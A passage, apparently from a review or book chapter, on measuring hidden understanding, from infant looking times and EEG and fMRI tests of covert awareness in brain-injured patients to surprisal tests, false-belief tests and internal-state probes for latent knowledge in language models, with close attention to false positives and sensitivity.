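Surprisal can be measured precisely, but a low value does not by itself show that the model has understood the text. A word may be probable because the model has followed the situation, or because the word is common, appeared earlier in the text or often occurs near other words there. The second explanation parallels the lean reading of infant looking times, which attributes longer looking to perceptual novelty.

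Matched pairs remove some of these explanations. The two texts in a pair are the same except for the property under test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of where some milk is. One text has Tom move the milk from the cupboard to the fridge, and the other has him move it from the fridge to the cupboard. Both then continue with "The next day it was". These are invented surprisals for two possible endings:

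| Where the milk ends up | "cold" | "warm" |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Cupboard | 3 bits | 4 bits |

"Cold" is less surprising when the milk ends up in the fridge than when it ends up in the cupboard, and the reverse is true for "warm". A researcher who looked only at the most probable ending would miss this, because that ending is "cold" in both rows. Comparing each word with itself removes the effect of how common it is, just as Bergelson and Swingley removed the effect of infants' preferences for particular pictures. Both texts mention both places, which also controls for simple association.

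A model could still succeed just by linking "cold" to a recent "fridge", because the text always mentions the milk's final location last. The researcher would need further versions, such as "to the fridge from the cupboard", to rule this out.

### Surprise in video models

The infant experiments translate most directly to models that process video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta. V-JEPA is trained on videos with parts missing and predicts an internal summary of each missing part instead of its exact pixels. To measure surprise, the researchers gave it the start of a video, had it predict the summary of what came next, and calculated how far the prediction was from the summary of what the video actually showed.

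Each test showed V-JEPA, a video model, two videos, one of which broke a physical rule. For example, a ball might roll behind a barrier and never reappear. V-JEPA passed if its average surprise was higher for the impossible video. It passed on 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys set, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. Chance is 50% on all three.

A video can produce a larger error simply because it contains more movement, an objection critics also raised to the drawbridge experiment. To check for this, Garrido and colleagues ran the same test on untrained networks with random weights. These networks scored about 51% on IntPhys but averaged 58% on GRASP's videos about whether objects have support, so some of the correct answers on those videos did not depend on learning. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98% on the support videos. It did not reliably beat the untrained networks on tests of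 colour constancy, collisions, or whether solid objects can pass through each other.

Comparing videos in matched pairs matters as much as how surprise is measured. When the researchers looked at IntPhys videos about hidden objects one at a time, average surprise did not separate possible videos from impossible ones well. Their statistics imply that a random impossible video would score higher than a random possible one only about 65% of the time, because some scenes are harder to predict for ordinary reasons. Using the most surprising moment in each video instead raises this to about 86%. The researchers also chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best result for each property, so the headline scores show the method at its best. With a fixed number, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance.

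Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA with two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accept video but reply in words. They showed these models both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Both models performed close to chance. In about 10% to 15% of cases, Gemini did not choose a video, for example replying that both were plausible, and the researchers counted these cases as errors.

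The language models had the extra task of comparing two videos and answering a question. For Qwen2-VL, the researchers also measured the probabilities of the two possible answers. These were often near 50% each, so they showed no clear preference that the reply had left out. The model's hidden states might still have distinguished the videos. The models also differed in their training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from asking in words. Both language models date from 2024, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

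### False-belief tests of language models

False-belief stories are already text, so researchers can give them to language models almost unchanged. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well on them as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, and performance fell sharply. Models may have seen the classic versions in training, and test writers can also leave clues by accident. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) notes that researchers had to replace an early set of such tests because its stories contained regularities that a program could exploit.

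*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used stories with stronger controls. In one, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees the move in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The text ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the model passes if it gives the right location the higher probability. The researchers varied which location came first and which came last, producing 192 versions of 12 stories. People get 83% of the false-belief versions right.

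They tested 17 models, including base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Van Duijn and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, cite it for the point that a base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the ability in its probabilities. The study supports the point about probabilities, but it does not measure how often models fail to answer in the required format, because the researchers did not ask them to write answers.

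The wording had a large effect. These are the scores of three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, at the end of its main training and before any training on instructions:

| Parameters | Wording | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 4% | 100% | 52% |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 69% | 63% |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 54% | 90% | 72% |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 56% |
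| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 83% | 75% | 79% |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 67% |

A researcher who used only false-belief stories with "thinks" would conclude that the two larger models had almost perfect understanding. But in the true-belief stories, these models often chose the old location even though Ed had watched the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from ordinary usage. People tend to say "Ed thinks" when Ed may be wrong and "Ed knows" when he is right, so "thinks" suggests a mistake. The verb affects human answers similarly, but less strongly.

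Signal detection theory helps separate the effect of this hint from the model's grasp of the story. If choosing the old location counts as a "yes", the largest model has a d′ of about 1.6 with "goes to get" and 1.7 with "thinks", while its criterion moves from −0.1 to −1.2. The change of verb made the model much more likely to choose the old location but hardly changed how well it distinguished a character who had watched from one who had not. In the 13-billion-parameter model, d′ fell from about 1.4 to 0.6, so the change also made that model worse at this distinction. These values are rough because each percentage is based on only 48 items.

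Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. They calculated the average difference between the states for the two wordings, then added it to the states of an instruction-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model as it processed "goes to get" stories. False-belief scores rose and true-belief scores fell, as they would if the text had said "thinks".

OLMo's training data is public, and the researchers found none of the test stories in it, but the model may have learned the general pattern of such stories. OLMo passed 80% on BLiMP, a large collection of matched sentence pairs that tests grammar, within 25 billion tokens of training, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false beliefs.

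Even a model that passed every version might not be doing what people do. Millière and Buckner point out that psychologists have independent reasons to think humans have a distinct ability to reason about minds, including its early development and its separation from general intelligence. We would need similar evidence for a model. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for it mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. They found a group of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. Besides beliefs, they tested false photographs, which show an object where it used to be, and tasks without natural language. They concluded that general mechanisms contribute to the model's success, though it may also have some that are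 specific to beliefs. The model therefore separates Ed's belief from the real location of the keys partly by using mechanisms that would also work for an old photograph of the hall.

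## Brain responses to commands in patients who cannot reply

Looking times and surprisal measure a reaction to an event. Researchers can instead ask adults with severe brain injuries for a particular response and look for it in their brain activity. They mainly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are more active, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

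### Imagining tennis

Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting awareness in the vegetative state*, studied a young woman five months after a road accident. She was in a vegetative state, in which people wake and open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. The researchers put her in an fMRI scanner and asked her several times to imagine playing tennis for about 30 seconds and then rest. In other periods, they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her home.

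In healthy people, imagining tennis activates an area involved in planning movement, while imagining a walk through the house activates areas involved in navigation. The woman's scans showed the same two patterns. To produce them deliberately, she had to understand each instruction, remember it, and keep imagining the activity until told to rest.

A brain can also respond to words without the person doing anything. The word "tennis" might automatically set off activity in areas that deal with movement. *Cogito ergo sum by MRI* (2010), an editorial on later work by the same group, repeats Nachev and Husain's objection that activity in a brain area is not enough to show the behaviour that usually goes with it.

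Owen's design makes it less likely that the brain activity was an automatic response. The activity lasted as long as the instruction required, whereas an automatic response to a single word should fade within seconds. General alertness at the sound of a voice cannot explain the result, because the two instructions produced different patterns of activity. But the instructions also used different words, so an unusually long automatic response to "tennis" remained possible.

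In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010) gave the two imagery tasks to 54 patients, and five succeeded. Two of the five had a diagnosis of vegetative state, according to *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025). The other three were in a minimally conscious state, in which patients show inconsistent but repeatable signs of awareness.

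One of the five then answered yes-or-no questions about their own life, such as whether their father's name was Alexander, by using one kind of imagery for yes and the other for no. The scans matched the right answer to five of the six questions and showed no clear response to the sixth. Someone choosing at random would get five out of five right only 3% of the time. An automatic response to the cue cannot explain the match, because the cue was always the word "answer" and the patient had to recall the facts to choose the correct imagery. Researchers have since given language models a similar instruction, to think about one thing while writing another.

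### The dispute over bedside EEG

EEG can be recorded at the bedside, while fMRI needs an expensive scanner that patients with some metal implants cannot use. In *Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2011) asked 16 vegetative patients to imagine squeezing a hand or wiggling their toes each time they heard a tone. The researchers trained a classifier on part of each person's EEG and tested whether it could distinguish the two kinds of imagery in the rest. The classifier performed better than chance for three of the 16 patients and nine of 12 healthy volunteers.

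No one could check independently whether the three patients had done the task, so the conclusion depended on the statistics. Cruse and colleagues shared their data and software with Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, who disputed the result in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013). They objected that the original analysis had treated each trial as independent, although the patients had heard the instructions in blocks, with many "hand" trials in a row and then many "toe" trials. Muscle tension and alertness drift slowly, so trials within a block resemble one another whether or not the patient imagines anything.

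This can make a weak result look strong. For one patient, the classifier was right on 61% of 202 trials. If the trials are independent, the standard error of a 50% guessing rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 202) = 3.5 percentage points,

so 61% is more than three standard errors above chance. If the 202 trials carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the standard error would be 11 points, and 61% would be unremarkable.

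Goldfine and colleagues found signs of this problem in all three patients. In two, accuracy fell to chance or below when the classifier had to distinguish blocks recorded further apart. They then used a permutation test, which compares the real result with those obtained after reassigning the "hand" and "toe" labels to whole blocks. Only one patient's result was still below the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.0286), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the many patients tested. The healthy volunteers who had passed before still passed.

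That one patient's p-value of 0.0286 was the lowest the test can give with four blocks of each kind. If the correction covered all 16 patients, that value could remain significant only if at least ten of them had values about as low. The reanalysis therefore could not have confirmed a response in only one patient with so few blocks, even if that patient had followed every instruction. Goldfine and colleagues accepted that a non-significant result does not show that a signal is absent. They aimed to show that the original method had not given convincing evidence of one.

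Cruse and colleagues published a reply in *The Lancet* in 2013. Two of them, Cruse and Owen, returned to the underlying problem with other researchers in *Risk, diagnostic error, and the clinical science of consciousness* (2015). They argued that different statistical methods can produce false positives or false negatives in the same patients, that both errors carry moral risks, and that researchers often have no independent way to tell which method is right.

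### EEG recordings without commands

Researchers can measure false positives by running an analysis on recordings from people who received no commands. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) did this for ten published methods in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They took ordinary clinical EEG recordings from 974 patients, marked times when commands could have occurred, and counted how many patients each method classed as positive. They then repeated the test on 730 new patients.

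Seven methods classed between 0% and 7% of the first group as positive. The other three had much higher rates:

| Method | Positive without commands, first group | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011, which compares the strength of EEG rhythms | 23% | 23% |
| du Bois 2026, which screens patients for training with a brain-computer interface | 22% | 25% |
| Guger 2018, which looks for a response to counted touches | 14% | 13% |

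The three methods also gave positive results for 12% to 27% of comatose patients a day after cardiac arrest. Repeated testing made this problem worse. When Gorenshtein and colleagues allowed seven attempts with the Guger method and counted a patient as positive if any attempt succeeded, the share of positive patients rose from 14% to 63%.

Some of the researchers who had criticised Cruse developed the Goldfine method, and they made a similar mistake by treating several estimates from the same command period as independent. When Gorenshtein and colleagues treated each command period as one unit, false positives among the new patients fell to 0.8%. The corrected method still detected a response in 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagery and rest. Goldfine and colleagues had also used their method in the reanalysis and found no response in any of the 16 patients,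 a result that excess false positives cannot explain.

The corrected method was much worse at distinguishing two kinds of imagery than at distinguishing imagery from rest. It distinguished imagining the left hand from imagining the right in only 4% of 47 people with recent strokes. A difference between imagery and rest may show only that the patient became more alert or tried to do something. It is therefore weaker evidence than the two distinct patterns in Owen's patient, though it may still show a response to the instruction.

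Cruse's 2011 method was among the seven with low rates. It classified about 2% of patients as positive in the new recordings, more than the 0.5% its rule implies but far fewer than the three in 16 that Cruse found. If the true false-positive rate were 2%, three or more false positives among 16 patients would occur less than 1% of the time. This makes chance a less likely explanation for Cruse's result, but it does not settle the dispute or prove that the three patients understood. Gorenshtein and colleagues chose the interpretation of each method that gave the fewest false positives, and their patients may not have had the same muscle activity as Cruse's.

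These percentages also depend on how the researchers rebuilt each method from its description. A second version of the du Bois method, written from the same publication, classed 96% of a set of recordings as positive, compared with 26.5% for the first. Researchers also cannot use recordings without commands to measure how often a method is wrong when patients hear commands but do not follow them.

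### The six-centre study

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the condition so far. It combined results collected between 2006 and 2023 from 353 adults at six centres in Europe and North America. Half had traumatic brain injuries, and the median time since injury was about eight months. Staff tested each patient with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standard bedside examination, and with fMRI, EEG or both within a week.

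At the bedside, 241 patients did not respond to commands. They were in a coma, a vegetative state or the lower part of the minimally conscious range, in which patients may follow an object with their eyes but do not obey instructions. The other 112 followed commands or spoke intelligibly at least some of the time.

During the scans, the patients heard instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". Harvard Gazette's *Study detects ‘hidden consciousness’ in brain injury patients* explains that they were told to stop 15 to 30 seconds later and had to repeat this cycle over several minutes. Of the 241 unresponsive patients, 60 (25%) passed. Earlier studies had mostly found that 10% to 20% did.

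The patients who could follow commands at the bedside should have done much better, but only 43 of the 112 (38%) passed. The tests missed the other 62%, even though their behaviour showed that they understood at least some instructions. The results also depended on which techniques the patients had:

| Technique | No response at the bedside | Response at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
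| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| Total | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

Patients who had both tests needed to pass only one, but this cannot explain the whole difference. Even if fMRI detected 18% of the unresponsive patients and EEG detected a separate 13%, the two together would detect only 31%, not 46%. The patients who had both tests, or the centres that gave them, must have differed in other ways. Detection rates at individual centres ranged from 2% to 45%.

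Bodien and colleagues also found that fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than they would by chance. This could mean that both tests mostly measure noise, but it could also happen if each test detects real cases but misses most of them, since the two would often miss different ones.

Among unresponsive patients with traumatic injuries, 36% passed, compared with 9% of those whose brains had lost oxygen, for example after cardiac arrest. Patients who passed had a median age at injury of about 30, compared with 45 for those who failed. Even among patients diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state, 28 of 140 (20%) passed.

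We cannot infer from the 25% how common the condition is among all unresponsive patients. Many participants joined because relatives had heard about the research, and those with older injuries had survived long enough to take part. The centres also analysed each patient's best result, and some patients had more attempts than others. Extra attempts help when a patient's alertness varies from hour to hour, but they also make a positive result by chance more likely.

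### Estimating the missed cases

If the tests miss 62% of patients known to follow commands, they presumably miss some unresponsive patients too. Suppose that a share p of the unresponsive patients can follow commands. If S is the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate, the share who pass is

observed rate = S × p + F × (1 − p),

and therefore

p = (observed rate − F) / (S − F).

With an observed rate of 25%, a sensitivity of 38% from the bedside responders and an assumed false-positive rate of 5%, this gives

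p = (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.38 − 0.05) = 0.61.

On these assumptions, about 61% of the unresponsive patients could follow commands, more than twice the share who passed. A patient who failed would still have a 50% chance of being able to follow commands.

The 61% estimate relies on the weak assumption that the tests are equally sensitive in both groups. A patient who obeys commands at the bedside may manage only a single hand squeeze on a good day, while the brain tests require several minutes of concentration. Some unresponsive patients may have much clearer minds than this and be unable to respond only because of damage to the pathways that control movement. The tests would detect these patients more often, so the true rate would be lower than 61%. Other unresponsive patients may understand a short command but tire even sooner than the bedside responders, in which case the tests would miss more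 of them and the true rate would be higher.

The estimate changes greatly with the assumptions. All the rows below start from the observed rate of 25%:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Implied share who can follow commands | Chance for a patient who passes | Chance for a patient who fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| 38% | 5% | 61% | 92% | 50% |
| 70% | 5% | 31% | 86% | 12% |
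| 38% | 15% | 43% | 66% | 36% |

In the centres' own checks, between 70% and 100% of healthy volunteers passed. The third row uses the 70% figure, which is probably too optimistic for people with severe brain injuries. The last row assumes a false positive rate closer to those of the weaker methods that Gorenshtein and colleagues tested. Bodien and colleagues designed their analyses to keep false positives low, but they cite Goldfine's 2011 method among those that the centres had checked in healthy people.

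Even with the same assumptions about errors, the estimate differs between groups. With a 5% false-positive rate for each test, and about 10% for patients who had both, the formula gives 50% for patients who had only fMRI, 47% for those who had only EEG and 74% for those who had both. Sampling adds more uncertainty, because the 38% figure comes from only 112 people. The 95% range for that figure alone would put the overall estimate anywhere from about 47% to 82%. The 61% estimate therefore suggests that the tests may miss many patients, but the data are too uncertain to give a precise figure.

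A group of known responders is still useful because it shows how often a test misses an ability that is present. Researchers who test a language model for hidden knowledge can measure this miss rate using facts that the model states reliably. As with patients who cannot reply, the rate may be higher or lower for facts that the model cannot state.

### Responses to words without a task

Patients who cannot sustain imagery for several minutes may still understand speech. Passive tests record the brain's reaction to language and require no deliberate response. The best-known test uses the N400, a negative shift in the EEG that appears around 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word does not fit its context. The N400 resembles surprisal in a language model, since both measure how well a word fits what came before.

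The N400 is reliable when researchers average over a group, but much less so in individuals. *Unconstrained multivariate EEG decoding can help detect lexical-semantic processing in individual children* (Petit, Badcock and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies of healthy people that found a significant N400 in at most 58% of adults and 56% of children. In earlier work, the same team had raised the share of children to 88% by training a classifier on signals from all the electrodes.

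They then tried to improve the test with 20 healthy children aged 9 to 12. The children saw short cartoons and heard sentences such as "The squirrel stored nuts in the tree" or "The squirrel stored nuts in the door". Each final word appeared in one sentence it fitted and one it did not, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising the sounds of particular words.

The classifier could use any difference in the EEG, at any electrode and any time in the second after the word. It detected a reliable difference in 13 of the 20 children (65%). The timing and location of the response varied widely between children, which helps explain why a standard test restricted to one location often misses it. With only 20 children, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 85%.

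These healthy children understood the sentences, so the test missed roughly a third of true cases. If the test has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 95%, and there is an even chance beforehand that someone understands, a negative result lowers that chance only to 27%. The sensitivity could well be lower in patients with damaged brains, whose EEG may be noisier and more varied.

The test was also not completely passive, because Petit and colleagues told the children to judge each sentence silently and occasionally asked them to report their judgement with a button. The classifier may have picked up that judgement as well as the response to the word, so a patient who only listens might produce a weaker signal.

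A positive result on a passive test supports a narrower conclusion than one on an imagery test. It can show that the brain distinguishes a fitting word from an unfitting one, but not that the patient can use the sentence to decide what to do. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* therefore separates cognitive motor dissociation from "high-order cortex motor dissociation", in which patients process language but show no evidence of conscious processing. Passive tests can still reveal language processing in patients who fail the imagery test. According to *Can she hear me?*, Schiff and colleagues reported in 2005 that speech activated language networks in minimally conscious patients much as it did in healthy people.

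### Use in the clinic

American and European guidelines support these tests, but Gorenshtein and colleagues describe both recommendations as weak. The 2018 American guideline allows the tests when the bedside examination remains unclear. The 2020 European guideline suggests considering fMRI or EEG with commands as part of a wider assessment. Also in 2020, the UK's Royal College of Physicians asked for more research before the techniques entered routine care.

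Few patients have access to tests of brain responses to commands. In a 2024 survey by Schnakers and colleagues, only 28% of 96 experts said they used tests that require patients to perform a task. The experts also preferred the term "covert awareness", which implies that the patient is conscious, to "cognitive motor dissociation", which describes a mismatch between brain activity and movement.

A false negative may contribute to a decision to withdraw life support from someone who understands what is happening, and a false positive may give a family unfounded hope. John Pickard, a neurosurgeon who worked on the six-centre study, said in a University of Cambridge statement that only positive results should guide a patient's care. This protects patients whom the tests miss, but it makes the false-positive rate especially important. Gorenshtein and colleagues recommend that laboratories report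 that rate, along with how often the test detects people known to respond, for the exact procedure they use, including the number of attempts they allow.

Patients who pass these tests also tend to recover sooner and have better outcomes a year after injury, as we would expect if the tests detected preserved abilities. But a patient with a less damaged brain might have a clearer EEG and recover better even without having followed the commands. We also cannot use recovery to identify patients who understood throughout but never regained the movement or speech to show it.

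## Classifiers trained on a model's internal states

Cruse and Petit each trained a classifier to find a response in EEG recordings. Probes work in the same way, but researchers train them on the hidden states of language models. They can learn to predict properties such as whether an answer is right.

### Building and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The researcher asks the model thousands of questions, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and labels each answer right or wrong. For each answer, they also record the hidden state at one layer and one token, which gives a list of numbers h. The usual probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

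p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the language model itself stays the same. This kind of probe is linear, because it only takes a weighted sum.

The researcher then tests the probe on new questions. Even a small model's hidden state can contain more than 2,000 numbers. A probe with that many weights and fewer training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only success on unseen questions shows that it has found a real pattern. The researcher also needs separate questions for choosing the layer, since choosing it by the test results would inflate the score.

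A probe's accuracy also depends on which token's internal state it uses. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in longer replies, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The probes worked best at the words that give the answer, here "Hartford". On trivia questions, a probe for the chat version of Mistral 7B had an AUC of 0.85 at those words and 0.71 at the end of the reply. The best method based on the model's output probabilities had an AUC of 0.75.

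A probe applied to the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. It may have detected only which questions the model tends to get wrong. An error detector can therefore do well without information about whether a particular answer is true.

### Looking for truth without labels

Labels are only as good as the people who provide them, and people may not know the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then looked for a probe that treated the two texts as a statement and its negation. If p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ the probability that the "No" text is true, training minimises

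[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5.

Across five models and ten datasets, these probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall. This suggested the probe had found knowledge that the misleading prompt did not affect.

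Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many properties other than truth satisfy the same formula. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms are then zero for every question, so the probe satisfies the formula perfectly.

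The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that a probe could sort into positive and negative. Accuracy at sorting the reviews this way fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word instead. When the text mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the probes learned to sort by Alice's opinion. A researcher who didn't know about Alice could mistake her opinion for the model's knowledge. Training with labels reduces this risk because the labels specify the property to be detected, but a probe can still use anything else that correlates with them.

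### Defining and measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues, who studied the Volvo question, define K as the share of correct–wrong answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They can compute K for any method of scoring answers, whether it uses hidden states or output probabilities.

For example, suppose a question has three correct answers (different ways of writing the same name) and four wrong ones, with these invented scores:

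| Correct answer | Score | Wrong answers it beats (scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 3 |
| Third | 0.3 | 2 |

There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and the correct answer scores higher in 9 of them, so K is 0.75. Because K compares answers to the same question, detecting that the question is hard does not improve a probe's K.

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried three:

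- the probability that the model writes the answer
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it, known as P(True).

An internal score may also use the hidden states. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

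They tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. These asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which record label represents a musician. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model judge them. They added the standard correct answer if it was missing, which was the case for 64% of questions. A linear probe supplied the internal score.

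The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. These differences are relative, so an increase from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as 40%.

P(True) was the best external score in every case, so the models could often recognise answers that they were unlikely to write. Much of the knowledge that seems hidden when a model has to produce an answer is therefore available when it only has to check one. On the Volvo question, P(True) ranked five of the eight pairs correctly, while the probability of writing the answer ranked three correctly. However, P(True) gave the correct answer "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98.

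For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The study's figures imply that the marriage questions had an average of more than 200 different candidate answers each, so a random ranking would seldom put the correct one first.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. This raised average accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% for the model's ordinary answers. Adding the correct answer to the samples whenever the model had failed to produce it would have raised accuracy to 32.0%.

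### When only the probe has training

The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues could test only a few. As in He and colleagues' study, the comparison also favoured the probe, because it had been trained on 2,000 labelled questions. Gekhman and colleagues kept the training facts separate from the test facts, so the probe could not have memorised the answers, but it could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like.

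Each correct training example was the model's first-choice answer, and each wrong one was sampled at a setting that makes unlikely words more common. A probe could therefore learn to score ordinary, well-formed names higher. This would help it rank the correct answers that the researchers added first, because those came from a database in standard form. The effect could account for some of the 9%, although the probe would still have to distinguish the correct answer from many other plausible names.

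*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) shows how much difference training can make. When asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right between 50% and 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Linear probes trained on the same models' hidden states were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. GPT-4.1, a larger model, answered 94% of the questions correctly without training on the task.

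A probe that can read the sizes of both numbers could compare them itself, even if the model had not. Yuchi and colleagues examined this by training other probes to estimate each number's size and then comparing the estimates. When the two numbers were close, this method's accuracy fell to chance. Probes trained directly on the comparison generally did better, and much better in four of the seven models, which suggests that those models had already compared the numbers.

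Two of the models, Llama 2 and Mistral, almost always chose the second number. Their scores of about 50% therefore reveal little about what they can distinguish, just as a child's score would if the child always pointed to the left.

Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to answer these questions. The averages for the seven models were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers before fine-tuning | 57.3% |
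| Answers after fine-tuning | 91.6% |
| Probe on the original model | 96.4% |

After fine-tuning, both the models' answers and the probe had benefited from training, and the gap between them shrank from 39 percentage points to 5. The models may have only learned to express a comparison they were already making, but fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it may also have improved the comparison itself.

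### Information already in the output

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked more closely at what the output probabilities contain. They gave models a set of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered "YES" to all of them, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for types of argument it had not been trained on.

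Most of this information was also in the model's output. Villuri and colleagues measured how much more strongly the model favoured "YES" than "NO" for each conclusion. This difference had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The model favoured "YES" more strongly for valid conclusions, but its criterion was so lenient that it answered "YES" to invalid ones as well.

When the researchers moved the threshold, using other types of argument to decide where to put it, accuracy rose to 81%. Signal detection theory predicts about the same figure. An AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, for which the best possible accuracy is

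Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.86) ≈ 80%.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, mainly by shifting the model's criterion. In larger models, the probe had even less to add:

| Model | Accuracy of written answers | AUC from output | AUC from probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 4-billion one largely because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

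A probe can also succeed on this task without following the argument, because some of the invalid conclusions sound wrong on their own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817. They then looked at conclusions that used the same words but swapped who did what. On these, a probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is much better evidence that the model had used the premises.

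They also tested the method on a task where the model should have little knowledge to detect. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had to say where an ant would end up after a series of moves, and it could not follow the longer paths. The probe's AUC on this task was only 0.58, so it gave little false indication that the model knew the answers.

These results weaken the general claim that models know far more than their outputs reveal, but they do not account for the results of Gekhman and colleagues. Moving a threshold does not change the order of the answers, so it cannot change K. The tasks also differ, since the logic questions supplied the necessary information, while the factual questions required the model to recall it. A fairer test of factual knowledge would be to train a classifier on the external scores too, using the same labelled questions as the probe. Researchers can also check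 how much a probe contributes by training it on random labels or, as in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), on another model's hidden states.

### Whether a probe works on other tasks

If a probe has learned to recognise truth, it should still work when the subject or the type of question changes. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews, and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, though the researchers also counted a probe as successful if it consistently ranked wrong answers above right ones. The probes rarely did better than a score based on the model's output probabilities, which needed no training.

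Probes transferred between some tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several ways of representing truth, each tied to particular skills.

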